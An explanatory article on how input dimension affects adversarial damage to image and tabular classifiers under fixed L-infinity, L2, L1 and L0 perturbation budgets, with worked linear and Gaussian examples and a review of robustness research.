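# Input dimension and adversarial damage under a fixed perturbation budget

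## What is a perturbation budget, and what does it mean to keep it fixed?

A classifier is a program that takes a list of numbers and returns a label. The numbers, or features, may be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the values in one row of a bank's customer table. The number of features is the input dimension, d. A greyscale digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, has 28 × 28 = 784 features. A colour photograph of 400 × 400 pixels has 480,000, because each pixel has three values.

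*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to an image can change a neural network's answer, often with no visible difference. The paper called the altered inputs adversarial examples. The changes have to be small for the result to mean anything, because an unlimited change could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Studies therefore limit the size of the change to a perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon).

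People disagree about whether an attacker with a fixed budget does more or less harm when the model has more features. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "fixed", because a budget can stay constant in one unit of measurement while growing thirtyfold in another.

### Measuring the size of a change

Let x be the original input and δ the list of d changes that the attacker adds to it. Under the definition that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give, the altered input is an adversarial example if it lies within distance ε of x and the model misclassifies it. The distance is usually a norm, a formula that turns the whole list δ into a single size. Four norms are common:

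- L-infinity is the largest change to any single feature. A budget in this norm is a cap on each feature, and every feature may use the whole cap at once.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of the change: square each entry, add the squares, take the root. All features share one allowance.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, again a shared allowance.
- L0 is the number of features that change at all, by however much.

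If four features change by 0.1, 0, −0.1 and 0.2, the L-infinity size is 0.2, the L2 length about 0.24, the L1 length 0.4 and the L0 count 3. Most studies also require the altered input to stay in its valid range, so a black pixel can only get brighter. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), for example, keeps inputs between 0 and 1 for all four norms.

None of these norms matches human perception very well. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) points out that changing one corner pixel by ε looks quite different from changing the entire image by ε, yet both changes have L-infinity size ε. It is probably better to choose a norm based on what limits the attacker in practice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the L-infinity cap by sensor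 precision. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should ignore a perturbation that changes every pixel by less than that. For yes-or-no features, Carlini and colleagues suggest L0 instead. In a table, where altering each column may require effort or money from a fraudster, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, limit how far each numerical feature moves and then try to reduce how many features move.

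### How attacks search within a budget

An attacker with a budget looks for the permitted change that most increases the model's loss, which measures how wrong the output is. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, does this in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether increasing or decreasing each feature would raise the loss, and then moves every feature by the full ε in the direction that raises it.

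Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, recomputes the gradient each time, and pulls the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses for a given image clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

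Minimum-distance attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label, so they produce a distance for each input instead of working within a budget set in advance. The original attack by Szegedy and colleagues did this by minimising a weighted sum of the change's squared L2 length and the loss on the attacker's chosen wrong label, adjusting the weight to find the closest image that fooled the network.

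These attacks are all searches that can miss the most harmful perturbation, so measured harm is a lower bound on the harm that the budget permits. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that a single failed attack is no evidence of robustness. Comparisons across d can be misleading because a PGD run with the same step size and step count might search a small input thoroughly and a large one badly. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) attacked image classifiers at several resolutions. They tuned the step size and allowed 5,000 steps for a similar reason, since they wanted to find the smallest change that would fool each model.

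### Damage, success rate and robust accuracy

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial damage as the average increase in loss that an attack causes. If the loss only counts errors, the damage is the drop in accuracy. With a smoother loss, the damage can keep growing after accuracy reaches zero, so loss may rise with the input dimension d while accuracy stays flat.

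Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that end up misclassified, and here studies differ in which inputs they attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attack only inputs that the model got right to begin with, which gives a simple identity:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

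Ben-Tov and colleagues divide by all test inputs, so an input that the model would have misclassified anyway can count as a success.

These measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose model A classifies 95% of clean inputs correctly and model B classifies 60% correctly. An attack then causes errors on half of the inputs A had classified correctly and 30% of those B had classified correctly, and both models' original mistakes stay mistakes. A looks more robust by robust accuracy (47.5% against 42%) and by error rate over all test inputs (52.5% against 58%). B looks more robust by damage, the drop in accuracy (18 points against 47.5), and by the attack's success rate on initially correct inputs (30% against 50%).

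This matters when d changes, because new features often raise clean accuracy, which leaves more accuracy for an attack to remove. Someone who reports only the drop in accuracy could conclude that extra features made the model weaker, even though its accuracy under attack went up.

Minimum-distance attacks give another measure, the mean or median distance to the nearest adversarial example. The success rate at budget ε is the share of inputs whose minimum distance is below ε. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead fix the success rate at 90% and report the distortion needed to reach it.

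### Converting one budget into another

Suppose the attacker changes each of the d features by the same amount e. The L-infinity size is e. The L2 length is the square root of the sum of d copies of e², which is e√d. The L1 length is e × d, and the L0 count is d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues write the general rule as ε_p = ε_∞ × d^(1/p), where p is the number in the norm's name.

With 10 features, a cap of 0.01 per feature gives an L2 length of 0.01 × √10, or about 0.03. With 10,000 features the same cap gives 0.01 × 100 = 1. In the other direction, an L2 budget of 1 spread evenly allows 1/√10, or about 0.32, per feature with 10 features, and 1/100 = 0.01 with 10,000. The L1 figures move faster still:

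| What stays fixed | What changes | d = 10 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity cap of 0.01 | L2 length of the full change | 0.03 | 1 |
| L-infinity cap of 0.01 | L1 length of the full change | 0.1 | 100 |
| L2 budget of 1 | Even share per feature | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| L1 budget of 1 | Even share per feature | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

So an attacker with a fixed L-infinity cap gains allowance with every added feature, while an attacker with a fixed L2 budget has the same total to divide among more features. The idea that a budget gets "diluted" in high dimension applies to the L2 and L1 rows but not to an L-infinity cap, because changing one feature doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

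Even under an L2 budget, extra features dilute the change only if the attacker spreads it evenly. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that the L2 length of any change lies between its L-infinity size and √d times that size. It is at the lower end when only one feature changes and at the upper end when all features change by the same amount. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1 and 10,000 features may still put the whole budget on one feature, or on the same ten features as before, so the extra features remove none of the attacker's options. But the model may rely less on those ten features once it has others. Whether many small changes then achieve more than a few large ones depends on how the model combines its features.

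Some authors avoid the ambiguity by dividing by d. Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as a root mean square per pixel, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the mean squared error, which is the squared L2 length divided by the number of features. Holding either measure constant lets the L2 length grow as √d. For example, a mean squared error of 0.0001 is an L2 length of 0.03 with 10 features and 1 with 10,000, the same lengths as under the cap of 0.01. If the mean squared error needed to fool a model falls more slowly than 1/d as d rises, the L2 length needed rises.

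Simon-Gabriel and colleagues favour letting the L2 budget grow with √d because this preserves the average ratio between the size of the image and the size of the perturbation, and so might track a constant threshold of human perception. That seems right for images. The argument is weaker for a fraudster who pays for each unit of change, because their total budget could stay the same when the bank adds a column to its data.

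### Three ways for the input to grow

The first way to raise d is to sample the same content more finely. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so d ranged from 12,288 to 480,000 while the subject stayed the same. With a cap of 0.01 on the change to each value, the maximum L2 length of the perturbation grows from 1.1 to 6.9.

One artificial way to raise the input dimension, credited to earlier work on MNIST, is to copy each pixel into a block of identical pixels. If each pixel becomes a 2 × 2 block and the attacker's change is copied in the same way, the change keeps its L-infinity size, but its L2 length doubles and its L1 length quadruples. The L2 distance between any two digits also doubles, so an L2 budget of 1 covers half as large a fraction of the distance between a 3 and an 8 as it did before. Keeping the L2 budget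 fixed in this setting therefore weakens the attacker, even though the larger images contain nothing new.

A model can also receive features that carry new evidence, such as another column in a medical table or a second picture of the same event. Ma (2026), in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, predicts the next day's move in the gold price from a 256 × 256 price chart, from an equally large image of technical indicators, or from both together. Using both doubles d from 65,536 to 131,072, and a cap of 1/255 on every pixel goes from an L2 length of 1.0 to 1.4. Unlike copied pixels, informative features can move the classes further apart relative to the noise, so the model gains something along with the attacker. (Ma draws both images from the same fifteen days of trading, so the second is partly redundant.)

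The weakest design compares different datasets. Mądry and colleagues' best models kept more than 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 features. That gap can't be attributed to dimension, because handwritten digits and photographs of animals and vehicles differ in far more than the number of pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues built their resized datasets partly to avoid this problem.

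### Why scaling is part of the budget

An ε of 0.01 means little without the units of the features. The smallest step in an 8-bit pixel has size 1 on a scale from 0 to 255 and about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues give it as 0.007 after the input conversion of GoogLeNet, the image classifier in their best-known demonstration. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner (2016) state in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that their distances use the 0-to-1 scale, so turning a greyscale pixel from fully on to fully off is a change of 1, not 255.

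Many models instead take standardised inputs, which are computed by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If a pixel on the 0-to-1 scale has a standard deviation of 0.25, a raw cap of 0.01 becomes 0.04 after standardising. Applying 0.01 directly to the standardised input would let the attacker change the pixel by only a quarter as much. Ma defines the budget on raw pixels and converts it for the model, so the raw limit stays the same.

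In tables the choice has larger effects, because the columns have different units. A single cap of 100 on the raw values would let an attacker choose any age but barely change an account balance. Ben-Tov and colleagues divide each numerical change by that feature's range and cap the result at 1/30. An age column that spans 60 years can then change by up to 2 years, and a balance column that spans 90,000 dollars can change by up to 3,000 dollars.

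Categories cause a further difficulty because models often receive them as one-hot codes, rows of zeros with a single 1 marking the category that applies. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) observes that switching from [0,1,0] to [1,0,0] moves the input a large, fixed L2 distance, while an attacker can change a numerical column by as little as they like. That distance is √2, about 1.41, so an L2 budget of 1 rules out every such switch. One-hot coding also increases d, because a column with fifty possible categories becomes fifty inputs, yet the attacker can still make only one substitution in it.

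## Why can tiny changes to many features add up?

The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Its score is w·x + b, where w·x stands for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … over all d features and b sets the threshold. The sign of the score determines the label. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the score changes by exactly w·δ, whatever the original input was.

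Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this weighted sum of features. Suppose an attacker wants to lower the score and may change each feature by at most ε. They lower every feature that has a positive weight by ε and raise every feature that has a negative weight by ε. Each change lowers the score, so the total drop is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This equals ε × a × d, where a is the average absolute weight and d is the number of features. If ε and a stay fixed, the drop grows in proportion to d. With ε = 0.01 and weights of size 1, changing ten features moves the score by 0.1, and changing 10,000 features moves it by 100.

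"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this on logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability. The model had to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. For a linear score, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds the exact worst change, because the gradient is parallel to the weight vector w everywhere. Changing each pixel by up to 0.25 on a 0-to-1 brightness scale raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A quarter of the brightness range isn't tiny, although people can still read the digits easily.

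Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the near-linearity of deep networks, whereas earlier guesses had blamed extreme nonlinearity. They argued that designers build networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, and that the networks therefore share the weakness of linear models. As evidence, they showed that a single FGSM step with the same cap made a maxout network (whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular points, misclassified 55.4%, with an average confidence of 1.2% in those mistakes.

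### The worst change under each budget

Hölder's inequality gives the largest possible shift for any of the usual norms. For any p and q with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

w·δ ≤ ‖w‖_q × ‖δ‖_p,

where ‖δ‖_p is the Lp size of the change and ‖w‖_q is the Lq size of the weights. The Lq norm is the dual norm of Lp. L-infinity pairs with L1, and L2 pairs with itself. If the budget holds ‖δ‖_p to ε, no permitted change can move the score by more than ε‖w‖_q, and some permitted change always reaches that limit (ignoring the valid range of the features).

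Under an L-infinity budget of ε, each term w_iδ_i is at most |w_i|ε, so the sum is at most ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) = ε‖w‖₁. The sum reaches this bound when every δ_i has magnitude ε and the same sign as w_i.

Under an L2 budget, the attacker's best change points along the weights, δ = εw/‖w‖₂, which gives a shift of ε‖w‖₂² / ‖w‖₂ = ε‖w‖₂. Features with larger weights change more. Under an L1 budget, the attacker changes only the feature with the largest weight, and the shift is ε times that weight.

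With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a budget of 0.1, the three shifts are 0.35 for L-infinity, 0.23 for L2 and 0.2 for L1.

Zhao applies the same inequality to nonlinear models by replacing w with the gradient of the loss. The result is an approximation that holds for small changes.

### How the shift grows with the number of features

The growth of the shift depends on what happens to the weights as d rises:

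| Weights | L1 norm | Shift, L-infinity cap of 0.01, d = 100 | Same cap, d = 10,000 | L2 norm | Shift, L2 budget of 1, d = 100 | Same budget, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of size 1 | d | 1 | 100 | √d | 10 | 100 |
| All of size 1/√d | √d | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All of size 1/d | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1/√d | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Ten of size 1, the rest zero | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | √10 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

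The top row corresponds to Goodfellow and colleagues' claim of linear growth. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected it by pointing out that weights usually get smaller as the number of inputs grows. Designers normally start a network with weights of variance 1/d, so that a neuron's output varies about as much with 10,000 inputs as with 100. A typical weight is then around 1/√d, and the shift under an L-infinity cap grows as √d instead of d. The growth would stop only if the average weight shrank as fast as 1/d, which happens if the score is a plain average of the features.

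The table can't show whether any label changes, though. Multiplying all the weights and b by 100 makes the shift 100 times larger but leaves every prediction unchanged. For a given d, the first three rows could describe the same classifier with its weights and b scaled differently. Comparing the attack with random noise avoids this problem, because rescaling the weights changes both shifts by the same factor.

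### Random changes mostly cancel

If independent fair coin tosses decide whether each feature goes up or down by ε, the expected shift in the score is zero. Feature i contributes a variance of ε²w_i², so the standard deviation of the total shift is ε‖w‖₂. An attacker who can change each feature by at most ε can shift the score by ε‖w‖₁.

The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is 1 when only one feature has a nonzero weight and √d when all weights have the same size. With 10,000 weights of 0.01 and a cap of 0.01 on the change to each feature, the attack moves the score by 1, while random noise typically moves it by about 0.01. Random noise could match the attack only if all 10,000 of its random signs matched the signs the attack uses.

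*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves that this ratio also determines, up to constant factors, how much larger uniform random noise must be than the smallest attack to change the label with some small fixed probability. When the weights point in a random direction, the ratio approaches about 0.8√d, so the √d gap is typical and doesn't require exactly equal weights.

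Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training. Training on FGSM examples lowered the error rate to 17.9%.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied a case between pure noise and a full attack, in which the attacker can combine only k randomly chosen directions in the d-dimensional input space. For a linear classifier, this attacker needs an L2 change about √(d/k) times as long as the shortest possible attack. That is roughly √d times as long with one random direction, but only ten times as long with a random 1% of the directions (k = d/100). The same rule holds for a curved decision boundary (the surface where the label changes)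 if the curvature is small enough. In tests on four image networks with k = d/100, the average change needed was 4% to 10% longer than predicted.

That agreement suggests that the boundaries of real networks are fairly flat near the data. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports experiments that split the straight line from an input to its FGSM version into segments on which the network is exactly linear. Lines in the FGSM direction crossed more of these segments than lines in random directions, and the paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The experiments do rule out the literal version of the argument, which requires the input and its adversarial example to share one linear piece. But the broader conclusion seems too strong, because a network is still nearly linear across many short segments if their slopes are similar, and the attack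 needs only a slope that stays roughly the same.

### Classifiers that look stable

A model can pass a demanding random-noise test and still fail under a much smaller attack. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured this on several image collections in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*. For CIFAR-10, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes, searched for a small L2 attack on each image, and then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each image they had attacked successfully. They counted an image as vulnerable to noise if any of the 2,000 changed its label.

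On the test images, median accuracy was 95.8% and attacks succeeded on 90%. Random perturbations up to twice as long as the attack found on each image caused errors on only 0.2% of those vulnerable images. This rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. For ResNet50, a network trained on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photograph collection, attacks succeeded on 94% of images, but random noise up to ten times as long caused errors on only 2.5% of the vulnerable ones. These ImageNet inputs have 150,528 features and CIFAR-10 inputs have 3,072, so the √d argument predicts the wider gap, although the datasets and networks also differ in other ways.

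Sutton and colleagues also proved a bound for a flat boundary. If an input lies at L2 distance r from the boundary and the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius R around the input, the chance of crossing is at most

½ × (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2).

With noise up to five times the distance, this is 6.5% for 100 features and about 10⁻⁸⁹ for 10,000. Random testing is therefore a very inefficient way to find adversarial examples in high dimensions.

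The paper's own CIFAR-10 results don't exactly fit a flat decision boundary. With 3,072 features and noise ten times the attack's length, the bound implies that at least one of 2,000 random draws would cause a misclassification for at most 0.02% of images. In the experiment, this happened for 41%. Either the networks' boundaries bend towards the images in many places, or the attack often missed a closer adversarial example.

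The bound also assumes that R stays fixed as d grows. Sutton and colleagues note that this isn't true of random noise with a fixed cap on each feature. With weights of 1/√d, such noise shifts the score by about ε at every d. This shift becomes small relative to the attack's, which grows as ε√d, but it doesn't shrink. They also constructed a case in which the typical distance to the boundary goes to zero as d grows, and random noise causes errors with a constant probability. The apparent stability therefore depends on the data being some distance from the boundary.

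### The shift matters only relative to the margin

The margin is how far the clean score lies on the correct side of zero. An attack changes the label if its shift exceeds the margin. For a linear classifier, the size of the smallest successful attack is therefore

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q,

as Zhao also derives. Rescaling the weights and b changes the top and bottom of this fraction equally, so the units of the score no longer matter.

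In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) challenged the linear argument by considering the margin. They pointed out that the shift w·δ grows in proportion to d, but so does the clean score w·x if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The ratio between them then stays constant, so high dimension alone does not make the perturbation more damaging.

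They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side, adding a little noise at both sizes, and training a linear support vector machine (a linear classifier that tries to keep a wide margin) on each version. Both classifiers had a clean error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took an L2 change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large size. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of pixels, gives root-mean-square changes of 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel. The attack therefore had to alter each pixel by about as much at both sizes, even though the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

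I think this objection succeeds against the claim that more features always help the attacker. It doesn't show that dimension is irrelevant, because Tanay and Griffin assumed that the clean score grows as fast as d. That depends on how much signal each feature carries.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an example where each feature carries very little information about the class. The images are square with d pixels, and show a vertical line in the first class and a horizontal line in the second. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount, a, in the first class and darker by a in the second. A linear classifier can't use the direction of the line, but it can add up the brightness of all the pixels. With weights of 1/√d and a suitable threshold, its score is a√d for the first class and −a√d for the second, so it makes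 no mistakes on clean images however small a is.

The L2 distance to the classifier's boundary is a√d, and no other linear classifier with perfect accuracy has a larger average L2 distance. The L-infinity distance is a√d divided by ‖w‖₁. Since ‖w‖₁ = √d, this distance is a, and it stays the same as pixels are added, while the L2 distance grows. In a 100 × 100 image with a = 0.001, changing every pixel by 0.001 is enough to bring the score to the threshold.

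Tiny changes to many pixels don't fool the classifier in Tanay and Griffin's toy problem. Their images are 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear support vector machine learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which anyone would notice. The classifier adds up 5,000 pixels, but each one differs between the classes by the full brightness range, so changes within a small per-pixel cap can't remove much of the difference.

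### A worked example with two classes

A simple model shows how signal, noise and budget interact. It has two equally common classes and d independent features. Each feature is normally distributed with variance 1 and has mean m in the positive class and −m in the negative class. All features are equally useful, so the linear classifier gives each one a weight of 1/√d and uses a threshold of zero.

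For an input from the positive class, the features sum to md on average, with variance d. After division by √d, the score has mean m√d and variance 1. The classifier is right if the score is positive, so

clean accuracy = Φ(m√d),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The negative class gives the same result by symmetry.

An L-infinity attacker shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁ = ε√d, and an L2 attacker shifts it by ε‖w‖₂ = ε. Therefore

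robust accuracy under L-infinity = Φ((m − ε)√d),

robust accuracy under L2 = Φ(m√d − ε).

The table gives accuracy under three assumptions about the signal: m is constant, the total signal m√d stays at 2, or m falls slowly, as d^(−1/4).

| Signal per feature, m | Budget | Accuracy, d = 100 | Accuracy, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | none | 84% | about 100% |
| 0.1 throughout | L-infinity, 0.05 | 69% | about 100% |
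| 0.1 throughout | L-infinity, 0.15 | 31% | about 0% |
| 0.1 throughout | L2, 0.5 | 69% | about 100% |
| 0.2, falling to 0.02 | none | 98% | 98% |
| 0.2, falling to 0.02 | L-infinity, 0.05 | 93% | 0.1% |
| 0.2, falling to 0.02 | L2, 0.5 | 93% | 93% |
| 0.1, falling to 0.032 | none | 84% | 99.9% |
| 0.1, falling to 0.032 | L-infinity, 0.05 | 69% | 3% |
| 0.1, falling to 0.032 | L2, 0.5 | 69% | 99.6% |

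When m is constant, the outcome under an L-infinity budget depends on whether the cap ε is above or below m. With m = 0.1, a cap of 0.05 removes half of each feature's signal, and the remaining 0.05 per feature is enough to identify the class almost perfectly from 10,000 features. A cap of 0.15 pushes the average of every feature past zero to the wrong side. Tanay and Griffin's constant ratio corresponds to m/ε here. The ratio doesn't change with d, but the noise averages out as d grows, so the model becomes more reliably right if m is larger than ε and more reliably wrong if m is smaller.

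Random noise barely lowers accuracy in this model. Adding or subtracting 0.15 at random on each feature raises the variance of the score from 1 to 1.0225, which lowers accuracy with 100 features from 84.1% to about 83.9%. The attack with the same cap lowers it to 31%.

When the total signal is fixed, adding features spreads the same evidence more thinly. Each added feature helps an L-infinity attacker but not an L2 attacker. Under the L-infinity attack, robust accuracy falls to 50% at 1,600 features, where m has dropped to the cap of 0.05, and keeps falling as more features are added. In the last three rows, the extra features raise clean accuracy and accuracy under an L2 attack but severely reduce accuracy under an L-infinity attack, even though all three rows use the same data and classifier.

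Damage eventually shrinks when each new feature adds more signal than the budget can remove. Under an L-infinity budget, the signal per feature, m, must stay above ε by some fixed amount. An L2 budget can remove at most ε from the total score, so m√d only needs to keep growing.

Damage, measured as the drop in accuracy, can rise and then fall as the number of features, d, grows. With m = 0.1 and a cap of 0.05, the damage is 2 percentage points for a single feature, peaks at about 16 points near d = 185, and then declines towards zero. Robust accuracy rises throughout. If one experimenter tested this model between 1 and 100 features and another tested it between 1,000 and 10,000, they would correctly report opposite effects of dimension on damage.

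### What the example takes for granted

The noise in the example is independent across features. If each new feature were an exact copy of the first, noise included, averaging them would not reduce the noise. Clean accuracy would stay at Φ(m) and accuracy under an L-infinity cap at Φ(m − ε) for every d. An L2 attacker would get weaker as d grew, as with the copied MNIST pixels. Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits are close to this case, which explains why their clean error rate didn't improve with 51 times as many pixels.

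The variance of each feature also stays at 1, and changing this can reverse the L2 result. Sutton and colleagues analyse two classes that fill overlapping balls of radius 1 in d dimensions. If the centres are 0.1 apart and d = 10,000, a flat boundary halfway between them misclassifies fewer than two clean inputs in a million, yet an L2 attack of length 0.1 succeeds on all but about two in a million. This happens because the radius stays fixed as d rises, so the noise in each direction shrinks roughly as 1/√d. Measured in units of that noise, a fixed L2 budget grows as √d and behaves like the L-infinity budget in the worked example.

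Equal weights are a further simplification. Suppose that feature i has its own signal m_i, and that the defender knows these signals and expects an L-infinity cap of ε. The attack leaves m_i − ε of each signal, so the best weights are proportional to m_i − ε, with zero weight on any feature whose signal is below the cap. Robust accuracy is then Φ of the square root of the sum of (m_i − ε)² over the features that remain. A new feature with a signal above the cap always helps this defender, and one with a weaker signal does no harm because they ignore it. (Weights fitted to limited data behave less well.)

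Training only for clean accuracy doesn't discourage a model from using weak features. Zhao describes a problem with one feature that nearly always matches the label and many normally distributed features that each weakly predict it. For example, suppose the first feature equals the true label, +1 or −1, 95% of the time, and 10,000 others have m = 0.03. The weak features together give a clean accuracy of Φ(3), or 99.9%, so relying on them improves accuracy. But an attack with an L-infinity cap of 0.06 reduces the accuracy of a model that relies on them to 0.1%. A model that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1. To be robust against this attack, the defender has to give up five points of clean accuracy and discard 10,000 features that predict the label.

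## Does a fitted linear model grow weaker or stronger as features are added?

The worked examples above assumed that the designer knows how informative each feature is. In practice, training has to estimate the weights from a limited number of samples, and adding a feature can change the estimates for all the others. Ribeiro and Schön (2022) studied how this affects robustness in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*. They wanted to reconcile research attributing adversarial examples to high dimension with newer results in which models with far more parameters than samples predicted better. A linear model has one weight per feature, so adding features also adds parameters.

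They studied regression, where the model predicts a number y instead of a label. The model's risk is its average squared error on new data, and its adversarial risk is the same average after an attack on each input.

### The error under attack

Suppose the clean prediction w·x misses y by some amount. As before, an attacker with budget ε can move the prediction by at most ε‖w‖_q, where ‖w‖_q is the dual norm (L1 for an L-infinity budget, L2 for an L2 budget). The attacker does best by pushing the prediction further from y, so the worst squared error is exactly

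(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖_q)².

If the prediction is off by 2 and the attack can move it by 1, the squared error rises from 4 to 9.

Expanding the square and averaging gives the risk, plus ε²‖w‖_q², plus a cross term of 2ε‖w‖_q times the average absolute error. The cross term is never negative and never larger than the other two terms combined. Therefore

risk + ε²‖w‖_q² ≤ adversarial risk ≤ 2 × (risk + ε²‖w‖_q²).

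If a model has low risk, its adversarial risk under a fixed budget can grow without limit only if the dual norm of its weights does too. The effect of extra features therefore depends on how they change the risk and the norm.

### The minimum-norm fit

Least squares normally has one solution when there are fewer features than samples, but with more features than samples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data exactly. Ribeiro and Schön use the set with the smallest L2 norm, called the minimum-norm solution.

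The risk of this fit can follow a pattern called double descent. It peaks when the number of features d is close to n, because the model then has barely enough parameters to fit every noisy sample and can do so only with very large weights. As d grows further, the model can fit the same samples with smaller weights, and the risk falls again.

The table shows this for independent features with variance 1, true weights with a squared L2 norm of 2, and label noise with variance 1. The risks and norms come from large-sample formulas by Hastie and colleagues that Ribeiro and Schön use. The last column also assumes that the features and noise are Gaussian.

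| Features per sample, d/n | Risk | L2 norm of the fitted weights | Risk under an L2 budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 22 |
| 1.1 | 11.2 | 3.4 | 95 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 19 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.56 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.17 | 4.1 |

As the number of features per sample rises from 2 to 100, the damage from the L2 attack falls from about 16 to about 1, while the risk barely changes. The paper's simulations, which used 300 samples, closely followed the predicted bounds.

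This robustness is not very useful, though. The fitted model resists the L2 attack because it barely responds to its inputs. It is approaching a model with all its weights at zero, which has a risk of 3 in this setting with or without an attack.

### Why the L1 norm doesn't shrink

Without label noise, the minimum-norm fit is the projection of the true weights onto the span of the n samples. If the samples point in random directions, the projection keeps on average a fraction n/d of the weights' squared length. The L2 norm of the fit is therefore about r√(n/d), where r is the L2 norm of the true weights. Ribeiro and Schön prove an upper bound of this order that also covers noisy labels.

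They only conjecture that the L1 norm averages about 0.8r√n for any d above n, and support this with 100 random projections at each size. The constant fits the earlier ratio of about 0.8√d for weights in a random direction, since 0.8√d × √(n/d) = 0.8√n. The conjecture can't hold for every set of true weights when d is close to n, because at d = n the projection leaves the weights unchanged, whatever their L1 norm. It's more plausible when d is much larger than n.

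With 100 samples and r = 1, the L2 norm of the model's weights falls from 0.5 at 400 features to 0.1 at 10,000, while their L1 norm stays near 8. An L2 budget of 0.1 can therefore change the prediction by up to 0.05 with 400 features and 0.01 with 10,000. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 can change it by up to about 0.8 in both cases.

These results are for regression. They look worse for the defender if the sign of the prediction decides a label, because the predictions shrink along with the weights. For independent features with variance 1, the standard deviation of w·x equals the L2 norm of w, so it also falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The L2 attack moves the score by a tenth of a standard deviation with either 400 or 10,000 features, so the extra features don't make the labels harder to change. The L-infinity attack moves the score by 1.6 standard deviations with 400 features and by 8 with 10,000.

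### How input scaling changes the answer

If every input is half as large, a linear model needs weights twice as large to make the same predictions. Its risk on unperturbed inputs doesn't change, but a perturbation of the same size can now shift its predictions twice as far. Ribeiro and Schön apply this to scaling factors that depend on the number of features, d. Dividing the inputs by √d keeps their typical L2 length constant as features are added. Dividing by √(log d) keeps the typical size of the largest feature roughly constant.

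| Inputs | What stays roughly constant | Largest shift, fixed L2 budget | Largest shift, fixed L-infinity cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rescaled | Size of each feature | Falls as 1/√d | Level |
| Divided by √(log d) | Largest feature | Falls as √(log d / d) | Grows as √(log d) |
| Divided by √d | L2 length of the input | Level | Grows as √d |

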